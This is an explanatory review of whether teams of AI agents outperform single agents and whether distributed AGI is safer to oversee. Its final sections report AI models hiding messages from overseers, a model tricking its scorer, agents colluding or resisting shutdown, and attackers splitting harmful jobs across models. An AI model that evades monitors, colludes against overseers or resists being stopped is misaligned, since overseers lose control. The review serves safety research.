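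Kim and colleagues used this taxonomy to study errors in their own teams. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8.3%. But teams made errors that a single agent can't, such as misreading messages and conflicting over who does what. Teams with an orchestrator made these errors in 1.8% of cases, and hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communicating, made them in 12.4%.

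The study's best-known result is that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the transcripts, rather than how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Measured by failed tasks, teams made only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

In the regression, error amplification has no significant effect by itself (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Only its interaction with the single agent's score is significant (p = 0.022). The independent team was also a weak design, because its program didn't compare the answers or take a vote. The results give some support to having a checker, but they don't show that central control is the best way to provide one.

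### Tests with equal budgets

Tran and Kiela tried to give single agents and teams the same budget by limiting thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, to between 100 and 10,000 per question. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks and required several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

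The five team designs were agents working in sequence, agents working on subtasks in parallel, agents with different roles, a debate between two agents, and several independent attempts with a judge. The table shows accuracy averaged over all models and both benchmarks.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) |
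| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (different roles) |

Teams beat single agents only at the smallest token budget, which left almost no room for reasoning. Much of this advantage came from faulty budget control, because Google treats Gemini's thinking limit as a guide that the model can exceed. With a limit of 100 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported 84 thinking tokens per FRAMES question when working alone and 281 when working as a sequential team. The team answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and the single agent 36.8%. On the two open models, which kept to the limit, the sequential team led by only 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

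The token counts are also unreliable. When Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a limit of 10,000 tokens, the reported count was 1,687 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. The comparison is cleaner with the DeepSeek model. With the same limit, a single agent answered 41.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly using 724 thinking tokens, while the debaters answered 36.0% correctly using 2,506.

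The one clear exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, which did better in a debate than alone at every budget. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, for example, it scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% alone. But the debaters' reported thinking tokens were three times the single agent's, and prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%.

The sequential team also beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, though the single agent still led at 30%. This fits the theoretical prediction that a team can do better when a single agent can't make good use of its context. Adding irrelevant sentences, which is closer to what happens in ordinary work, did not change which did better.

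Experiments can also set equal budgets for designing the team and the single agent. In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to improve the prompts of a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same small model. They allowed the same number of model calls for improving a single agent. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team also needed 1.8 times as many calls per task, and its critic never changed what the executor did.

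Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined the results of nine earlier studies, including those by Tran and Kiela and by Kim and colleagues. In 474 comparisons where the single agent could also make several attempts or had a matched resource limit, the team did not beat the single agent 74% of the time and was 4.2 points less accurate on average. Teams appeared to beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single agent could try more than once. Six of the nine studies were designed to test claims about teams sceptically, so the 74% is not a reliable estimate for teams in general.

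*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, finds that teams use computation more efficiently than single agents when both use their best settings. The strongest design was a mixture of agents, in which agents read a set of earlier answers and combine them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the same design with an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it did 7.2 points worse than a vote using the same number of tokens. This may be because small models are poor at combining answers.

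### Large teams of coding agents

Coding products such as Codex and Claude Code now let one agent hand parts of a job to subagents. Lyu and colleagues tested such delegation on ProgramBench, where agents must rebuild a program they can run but whose code they can't read. Hidden tests then compare the copy with the original. The table gives the share of tests passed on 30 randomly chosen programs and the average gain on 16 hard ones.

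| Model | Single agent | With subagents | Cost of team relative to single agent | Gain on hard programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times | 8.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times | 6.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times | 2.8 points |

At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well as the team on the random programs. More than half of the team's 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one program. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same program differed by about seven points on average, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one setup is better. A team led by GPT-5.6 Sol, with the smaller and cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna as its subagents, cost slightly more than Sol alone and scored 2.2 points lower.

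It is unclear whether the gain will shrink or grow as models improve. The gain on hard programs fell across the three models, which suggests that better models need less help, but the median gain on the ten hard programs in the random sample rose from 2.0 to 8.4 points.

Much of the team's advantage on hard programs came from checking its work more thoroughly. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent often stopped as soon as its own tests passed, even though many hidden tests still failed. When Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to examine the original program thoroughly before starting, the single agent's score rose by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. Subagents raised the score by 8.8 points but nearly quadrupled the cost. The instruction did not help GPT-6.1 Sol, which already worked about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping.

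In runs of several hours, teams did better at equal cost on one of three programs, slightly better on another and worse on the third. In these runs, the single agent got stuck. On a program that displays differences between files, one agent spent its first hour after a restart on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no more tests than before. A single agent that restarted with an empty context every three hours made faster early progress. Starting from the same code, it gained about as much as a new team for the same money.

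Other experiments use far larger teams. In February 2026, Anthropic described how 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that can build a working Linux kernel. The experiment didn't include one agent working alone on the same job, so it doesn't show how much the teamwork contributed.

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with teams of up to 1,024. The teams have no orchestrator, so each agent picks a piece of work, announces it on a shared board, tests the result and merges it into the common code. On the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, with six hours for every team, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% for one agent to 20.7% for eight, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the share rose from 33.9% for one agent to 50.9% for 128 and 55.1% for 1,024.

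Zhan and colleagues gave every team the same amount of time but not the same amount of computation, and they report no costs. The 1,024 agents started in stages and had about 4,800 hours of working time in total, compared with six for the single agent. The team therefore had roughly 800 times as much working time and scored 1.6 times as high. The experiment shows that more than a thousand agents can work on one program without interfering with one another so much that they can't make progress. Kim and colleagues had found that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four, but larger teams avoid this limit by using a larger budget.

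*AutoSwarm* (2026) reports pass-rate gains of 10 to 15 percentage points on long command-line tasks with three cheaper models. These gains could again reflect better organisation, more computation or both. Careful tests are expensive. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares three coding agents with and without parallel subagents on 354 tasks. The comparison took 2,124 runs and $20,780 worth of tokens.

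Lyu and colleagues expect large teams to suit mathematics and literature searches better than programming. A team can try many proofs and keep one that passes a check, or send agents to search different sources, without having to make all the agents' work fit together. This may explain why some tasks suit teams better than others, but it doesn't show that a team beats a single agent with the same budget.

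### Computation, speed and complementary skills

A team can beat a single agent because it uses more computation, because its members work at the same time, or because they have different skills or information. Extra computation explains most of the early successes in debate and voting. The 1,024 agents offered speed through parallel work, which can be worth paying for when a deadline is close. On NL2Repo, a benchmark in which agents write Python libraries, Lyu and colleagues found that teams finished in 19 minutes on average, compared with 27 for a single agent, but cost 3.8 times as much.

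Copies of one model can provide both of these advantages. The usual argument for patchwork AGI, however, depends on agents having complementary skills. Most of the experiments don't test this, because every agent runs on the same model and sees the same material. Only five of the twelve experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 deliberately gave agents different models, expertise or information, and one of those five did so only in a small side experiment.

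*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, comparing teams of agents with their most expert member. The teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the expert, even when the agents knew who the expert was. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more. Compromising also made the teams harder for a malicious member to mislead. An orchestrator that sends each question to the expert would avoid the compromise, but it would have to identify the expert in advance.

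Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested whether agents can combine separate pieces of information. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also had private facts that favoured the right one. After a debate, the agents chose correctly 18.2% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The five agents had all the necessary facts between them, but they all disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of cases. The agents were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger models may share information better.

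Studies of teams that mix different models are somewhat more encouraging. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) finds that choosing models whose errors differ produces better teams than choosing only by individual quality. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) compares mixed teams with the best same-model team at the same cost and finds that some mixtures do better, and others do worse, particularly on software repairs. Both results are about how to put a team together, and neither shows that the team can do something its best member can't do with the same budget.

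In the side experiment by Kim and colleagues, 13 mixed teams did web research. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored two points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. The models differed more in overall strength than in what they were good at, so the experiment was a poor test of specialists.

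A direct test of the patchwork hypothesis would use tasks that every agent on the team nearly always fails alone, even when given the team's whole budget. The agents would need different training, tools or data, and the orchestrator would have to find out for itself which agent could help. None of the five studies combined these conditions.

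## Collective intelligence in human groups and in open agent societies

Psychologists have studied groups of people for much longer than anyone has studied teams of agents, and the people in their experiments differ in knowledge and skill. *Collective intelligence in teams*, a 2022 review, distinguishes two meanings of *collective intelligence* in this research. One is synergy, in which a group achieves more than its members could separately. A patchwork AGI would need this kind. The other is a group's general ability to do well at many kinds of task compared with other groups. A group can rank high in this general ability and still do worse than its best member would alone.

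### A general factor in group performance

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method, can summarise this pattern in a single score, which psychologists call general intelligence. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) looked for a similar factor in groups.

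In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text, and then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task. In total, 699 people took part.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, explained 43% of the variance in scores in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor. A group's *c* score also predicted how well it played checkers, with a correlation of 0.52.

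The 43% is less impressive than it sounds. With five tasks, the average factor explains 20% of the variance even if the scores have nothing to do with one another. In the first study, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.28. If every pair of tasks had exactly this correlation, the first factor would explain

(1 + 4 × 0.28) / 5 = 42%

of the variance. But a correlation of 0.28 means that a group's score on one task predicts only about 8% of the variance in its score on another.

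The study became famous mainly for what went along with *c*:

| Feature of the group | Correlation with *c* |
|---|---|
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Share of women | 0.23 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Inequality in speaking turns | −0.41 |

Social sensitivity here means the ability to judge what people are feeling from photographs of their eyes. Women scored higher on this test than men, which largely explained the result for women. Some of the groups wore badges that recorded who spoke, and those in which a few people dominated the conversation had lower *c* scores. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

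If these results hold generally, developers could make a network more capable by improving how its agents interact, without improving the agents. But social sensitivity accounts for about 7% of the variance in *c* and intelligence for about 2%, so the difference is small. The results are also only correlations, so equal turn-taking may help groups do well, or groups may share turns more equally when the work is going well.

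### The dispute over the factor

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many tasks. They also pointed out that some groups seemed to have made little effort. A group that barely tries will do badly at everything, which makes the tasks look related even if there is no general ability. Credé argued that performance depends on several separate things, such as leadership and communication, according to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017).

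The results of attempts to repeat the original finding differ by research group. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, collected 14 studies with 19 independent samples. Woolley or her co-authors had worked on 12 of the samples, and all their attempts reproduced the factor, while all the attempts by other researchers failed at least partly. Bates and Gupta, for example, found a factor of the usual size, but the members' own intelligence explained much of it.

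This pattern could have innocent causes. The researchers used different tasks, and some of the independent studies used only three, which is very few for finding a general factor. About 80% of the studies also had too few groups to detect the correlations reliably.

When Rowe and colleagues pooled the results, *c* correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks. In the few studies that also measured individual intelligence, members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.06. This favours Woolley, but three earlier meta-analyses of group performance found an average correlation of 0.28 for individual intelligence.

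The largest analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong evidence for the collective intelligence factor, *c*. The way a group collaborated was the best predictor of *c*, about twice as important as the members' individual skill, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021). But Woolley and her original co-author Thomas Malone were among the researchers, so this was not an independent confirmation. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) later found that a more complicated model, with separate factors for a group's memory, attention and reasoning, fitted the same data better.

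The type of task seems to matter a lot. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, gave 105 pairs of students problems with one right answer, such as logic puzzles. The pairs' collective intelligence correlated at 0.65 with their members' average intelligence. Part of that correlation comes from the study's design, which used two halves of the same puzzle test to measure individuals and pairs. Social sensitivity still helped, but equal turn-taking did not. *High-performing teams* (2024) found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, social sensitivity or the share of women.

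Groups probably do have some general ability, at least for problems with clear answers. The claim that interaction matters more than the members' ability rests mostly on work by Woolley and her collaborators. Anyone building a network of agents should therefore not count on good communication to make up for weak models.

None of this shows that groups outperform their best members. In Blanchard and colleagues' study, pairs answered 70% of one set of trick questions correctly, compared with an average of 48% for their members individually. A pair can beat that average without beating its better member if one member knows the answer and the other accepts it. The pairs also had more time to think, because they discussed each question after both members had tried it, much like the teams of agents that used more computation than the single agents they beat.

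### Hidden profiles

A group is most likely to outperform all its members when each of them knows something the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups pool this knowledge. Students read about three imaginary candidates for student president, then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups, every member read all the information, while in others each member read only part of it, selected so that A looked bad. The table shows one version, without the neutral facts and the third candidate.

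| Information | Good points of A | Bad points of A | Good points of B | Bad points of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held by the whole group | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Read by each member | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each member knew two good points about A that nobody else in the group had read. If all four had shared theirs, the group could have seen that A was better. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because no member can tell from their own information alone which option is best.

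When everybody had all the information, 83% of groups chose A. When the information was split, only 18% did, fewer than if they had picked at random, although the students knew that others might have information they lacked. Discussion often made matters worse. In the version in the table, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. One is that a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. If each member has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning any fact they have read, a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). The other is that people argue for the candidate they already prefer, so they tend to leave out facts that count against that candidate.

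Seven of the groups with split information chose A. Each had at least two members who had preferred A from the start, so the discussion may not have revealed A's merits to anyone.

Changing how a group talks can help. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hidden profile about hiring. In some groups, an AI model that did not know which candidate was best summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members and questioned early agreement. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with this help and 32.6% of groups without it.

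Better sharing of information may explain only part of that gain. Of the six private facts about the best candidate, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without help and 2.3 when the model addressed the whole group. When it advised each member privately, groups mentioned 1.9, not a significant increase, yet they chose correctly as often as the groups it addressed as a whole. Both kinds of help made groups much more likely to be unanimous. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, more agreement could have raised the success rate by itself.

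### What carries over to agents

Agents can avoid some of the causes of hidden profiles. People forget much of what they read and have to take turns speaking, but an agent can send everything it has read in one message. Developers could require each agent to post all its facts before any agent recommends an option. This would work well for five agents, but a thousand agents might produce more text than any of them could use, so they would again have to choose what to mention.

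Making messages easy to send also doesn't guarantee that agents will share what they know. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment gave five agents a hidden profile task, and they chose correctly about as rarely as the students had.

Unlike people, agents can be copied, so developers can also give one copy everyone's files, leaving no information to pool. In the same experiment, a single agent with all the facts did far better than the group. Hidden profiles therefore matter most where privacy rules or business secrets prevent any one agent from having all the information, which is also where the patchwork hypothesis is most plausible.

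Copies of the same base model are likely to understand one another's messages well. But if each copy reads a selection of facts that favours the wrong option, they will probably all start out preferring it, and none will argue for the right one. Students varied more in their first impressions, which is how some groups came to have two early supporters of A.

The correlations that Woolley and colleagues found are harder to apply to agents because they come from differences between people, while copies of one model all have the same underlying skills. There is also no particular reason for agents to take equal turns, since an orchestrator's role may require it to send most of the messages.

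Social sensitivity may have a counterpart in agents, even though they don't look at one another's eyes. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (2014), Engel, Woolley and colleagues found that the eye test predicted collective intelligence equally well in groups that talked face to face and groups that used text chat. The test therefore seems to measure a broader skill at working out what other people think. A similar skill would help an agent work out what another agent knows and ask for it. However, Barlow and Dennis found no general factor of collective intelligence in groups that communicated by text, which is how most agents communicate.

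The participants in all these experiments had also agreed to work on the task and to discuss it with their group. An open network does not guarantee this, and agents that meet online may have no reason to answer one another.

### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where more than two million AI agents can post, comment and vote without assigned roles or tasks. The agents run on OpenClaw, software that gives a model a memory and has it repeatedly browse, post and respond. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the site to find out whether collective intelligence appears by itself when enough agents are connected. They count a group as collectively intelligent only if it outperforms its best member alone.

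They set up agents that looked like ordinary members and had them post problems of three kinds. The hardest were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. The next 103 were arithmetic problems with the necessary facts spread over several comments. For example, a post asked how many points a basketball player had scored in four years, and separate comments gave the games per year and the points per game. The last 50 were counting games, in which an agent only had to reply with the next number.

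| Problem | Posts | Posts with outside comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level questions | 2,158 | 35 (1.6%) | 3 threads reached the right answer |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 10 (9.7%) | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Counting | 50 | 15 (30%) | 6 of 17 comments were right |

On the expert-level questions, threads reached the right answer in 0.14% of cases. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. These were the strongest models in common use among Moltbook's agents. Both could probably have done better, because Li and colleagues had switched off their extended reasoning.

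The 0.14% is low mainly because 98.4% of the posts got no comments. The score is the share of posts that drew comments multiplied by the share of those threads that were right:

1.6% × 8.6% = 0.14%

If every post had drawn comments of the same quality, the score would have been about 8.6%, or 60 times as high. On the 35 questions that did get comments, three threads were correct, while GPT-5.2 answered five correctly (14.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered seven (20.0%). Answer quality therefore accounts for a gap of about a factor of two, and even that estimate is uncertain because the counts are so small.

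The arithmetic problems support the same conclusion. Agents rarely tried to solve them, but those that did nearly always succeeded, so they could evidently read several comments and combine the facts. However, there were only twelve attempts, and the agents that chose to answer may have been more capable than the rest.

The arithmetic test was also much easier than a hidden profile. Li and colleagues' agents had already posted all the facts in one thread, and the question told readers to look for them in the comments. Answering agents had to find and combine the facts, but no other agent had to realise that it held a useful fact and decide to share it. Stasser and Titus' students failed at this step, so 11 correct answers out of 12 don't show that agents would do better than the students.

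Agents might also have ignored some posts because they couldn't solve the problems, and they did comment more often on the easier ones. But inability can't explain why they left 70% of the counting games unanswered, since any of the models behind them can add one to a number.

When agents did comment, they seldom worked on the problem. Li and colleagues judged 76.5% of the comments on the expert-level questions to be superficial or irrelevant, such as praise for an interesting post. Only 3.6% contained correct reasoning. The researchers also removed the comments that gave answers and showed the remaining discussion to nine models. Three models did better, five did worse and one did the same, and most of the changes were only one or two questions.

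The rest of the site was similar. Popular posts drew more agents, up to about ten on average, but most agents replied only once, so they could rarely correct or build on each other's answers. No thread on the expert-level questions reached a correct answer that none of its individual comments contained.

These results are strong evidence that connecting many agents is not enough for collective intelligence. But the agents almost never worked together, so the results are much weaker evidence about what they could do by cooperating.

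### Cooperation with and without a shared goal

By contrast, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents cooperated over several days in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Moltbook had more than a thousand times as many agents, so size does not explain the difference. The OpenAI agents shared an evaluation and an aim, which gave each of them a reason to take an interest in the others' work. An agent on Moltbook gains nothing by solving a stranger's arithmetic problem, and praising the post takes less effort.

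A shared goal is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the agents also ran on different models and in different settings. A better test would be to give some of Moltbook's agents a common task, leave the others as they are, and compare how often each group responds to the same posts.

Agents can also have reasons to cooperate without sharing a goal. In designed teams an orchestrator tells each agent what to do, whereas in a market an agent can earn money by answering a question unrelated to its own task. Tomašev and colleagues envision the patchwork as this kind of economy, in which agents look for help because they need it and pay for it. Moltbook lacks these incentives, so its poor results do not refute their hypothesis, but they do count against any version in which general capability appears simply because enough agents can reach one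 another.

Cooperation alone would not make a network generally capable, and neither Moltbook nor the July case tested whether the agents had complementary skills. But a network's performance could change quickly if its agents had a reason to work together. The agents that ignored 93 arithmetic problems could probably have solved most of them, and their owners could get them to try with a payment or a new instruction, without a better model.

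## Whether distributed AGI would be safer than a single system

A network of AI agents could become very capable if the agents have a reason to cooperate. It might also be easier to control than a single system of equal ability, because the agents have to send one another messages. Researchers can't yet reliably read the reasoning inside a model, but when one agent asks another to extract figures from a filing, it has to write the request down. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network may be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI. Overseers would regulate the exchanges between agents instead of trying to align one opaque system.

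### The case for a network

A network also makes it natural to limit what each agent may do. For example, an agent that runs code might be allowed to contact one that reads private data only through a gateway that people monitor. Agents can also check one another's work, as Drexler hoped AI services would. If many organisations own the agents, no single developer has all the power.

A developer can get some of these benefits with a single system by restricting its permissions for each job, recording every tool it uses and monitoring the reasoning it writes out before acting. The agents in a network also still do much of their thinking internally. The real advantage of a network is that it can divide a job into small steps, so that less hidden computation happens between readable messages.

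Overseers may also miss what a message means. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models tried to hide messages in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, although nobody had trained them to do this. They did better when sender and recipient shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

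How much an overseer can read and control depends on who runs the network. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes networks that one organisation governs, networks whose owners agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. One organisation can reach every agent only in the first case. An unplanned patchwork would have many owners, so it would be much harder to control unless somebody first built a controlled market for agents.

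### Whether agents would catch one another's mistakes

Suppose three agents check a piece of work, and each misses a certain fault with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. Now suppose that with probability 0.3 they share one outcome, so that they all catch the fault or all miss it, and that otherwise they are independent. The chance that all three miss it is

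0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.0307

or about 31 times as high. Nearly all of this comes from the shared outcomes, which extra checkers do nothing to prevent.

| Checkers | Each one's chance of missing the fault | Chance of a shared outcome | Chance that all miss the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | none | 0.10% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% | 3.07% |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 3.00% |
| 3 | 5% | 30% | 1.51% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 1.09% |

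Adding seven checkers barely reduces the risk. Making each checker twice as reliable halves it, and using checkers that overlap less reduces it even further.

Measurements suggest that AI models' errors overlap a great deal. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it stayed about the same without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Correlations between human forecasters' errors usually range from 0.1 to 0.3.

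In the three-checker example, the chance of a shared outcome equals the correlation between any two checkers' results. With a correlation of 0.77, all three would miss the fault 7.7% of the time, so the second and third checkers together would catch less than a quarter of what the first missed. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for work where checkers can find the fault by looking. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong about it, which raises the correlation between forecasts even if the forecasters think independently. The three models are also older.

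In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong.

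These percentages can't replace the 30% in the table, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. They matter most when a system checks an answer by asking another model and comparing the two answers. Suppose the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the comparison misses 30% of the first model's errors. It would miss only 17% if the models chose their wrong answers at random.

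*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. If so, the agents in a patchwork of the best available models would check each other less independently than weaker agents would.

A checker can also be independent because it works differently. A program that runs the code may expose a fault that every model missed when reading it, and a person may notice that the code solves the wrong problem. This independence matters for the layers of protection proposed by Tomašev and colleagues, who expect them to be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Three layers that all rely on the same base model for their judgments would not meet that condition.

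Independence doesn't help if the agent can manipulate its checkers. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to trick language models. They asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would do the scoring, but never when told that a person would.

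### How networks fail

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an arrangement that would be better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete or to monitor one another. Seven risk factors make these failures more likely.

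| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A seller's agent knows of a fault in a used car that the buyer's agent can't detect |
| Network effects | A false claim passes from one agent to many others |
| Selection pressures | Customers keep choosing the agents that bargain most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Two pricing programs on Amazon react to each other until both ask $24 million for a biology textbook |
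| Commitment problems | An automatic threat can't be withdrawn after a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | Narrow chemistry tools that are harmless separately can together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | A hijacked agent sends malicious instructions to its partners |

Whether such failures make a network more dangerous than a single system depends on the kind of harm.

### Takeover

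In a takeover, AI systems seize control against people's wishes. A single system with bad goals would have those goals in every copy and would need no allies. Agents with different goals would first have to agree on a plan, and any one of them could reveal it.

Copies of one model might be able to cooperate without communicating. Hammond and colleagues describe what the writer Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, in which an agent that meets a near copy of itself reasons that the copy will probably choose as it does, and so decides to cooperate. They discuss this as a way to avoid conflict, but it could also help agents collude against their overseers, who would find nothing suspicious in the agents' messages.

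Drexler argued in 2022 that developers could prevent collusion by giving agents different training data and objectives and by restricting their communication. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether oversight methods withstand collusion. They also knew of no case in which advanced agents had formed a collective with dangerous goals or abilities of its own. The roughly 1,200 agents that cooperated in July 2026, even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, come much closer to such a case.

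A network is also harder to stop. A developer can switch off a single system if it runs only on computers the developer controls. In a network, an order to stop has to reach every job that agents have passed to other agents, and when the agents belong to different companies, nobody may have a complete list of those jobs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful collective could use its resources to resist, or even take over the infrastructure meant to control it.

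A single system therefore seems to pose a greater risk of takeover than a network whose agents have different goals. If most of the agents run on a few base models, the network loses much of this advantage and is still harder to switch off than a single system.

### Misuse

A network looks more vulnerable than a single system to deliberate misuse by outsiders. An attacker can divide a harmful job into parts that seem innocent and send each to a different agent, so that no provider sees the whole. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment that combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker Llama model whose safeguards had been disabled. Each model alone produced vulnerable code on request less than 3% of the time, but the two together did so 43% of the time, because each handled the parts that the other couldn't or wouldn't do.

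Attacks can also spread through a network. In another experiment, one doctored image could compromise up to a million agents, which passed on its instructions in their ordinary exchanges. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of compromised agents doubled each round, for example, 20 rounds would be enough to reach a million.

The developer of a single system sees each customer's whole request and can refuse it. That protects against misuse only if the developer keeps the system secure and doesn't misuse it. A company or government with sole control of an AGI could use it to seize power, and no rival would have a comparable system to oppose it with. A single system therefore looks safer than a network only if the people in charge of it are less of a danger than everyone else.

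### Accidents

Small errors can build up as agents pass work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested how well it could answer questions about the original facts. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers on average, which might seem acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and asking for a humorous version makes some loss of detail likely. But the experiment shows how testing each agent separately can miss errors that build up along the chain.

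It may also be unclear who should fix the problem. Suppose a bank's agent freezes the wrong customer's account because it relied on an identity check by a second company's agent, which used a third company's document reader. Each company can blame the others, and none has a strong reason to look for the fault. With a single system, the developer is an obvious place to start. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, lists diffusion of responsibility first.

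A fault in a single system can affect all its users at once. In a varied network, agents that ran on other models would keep working and could take over some of the failed agents' jobs. A single system is therefore more exposed to one very large accident, but only if the agents in the network don't share its weakness. A network is likely to have more small accidents, especially where handoffs are frequent and nobody checks the final result. A patchwork built on two or three base models could have frequent small accidents and also be exposed to a very large one.

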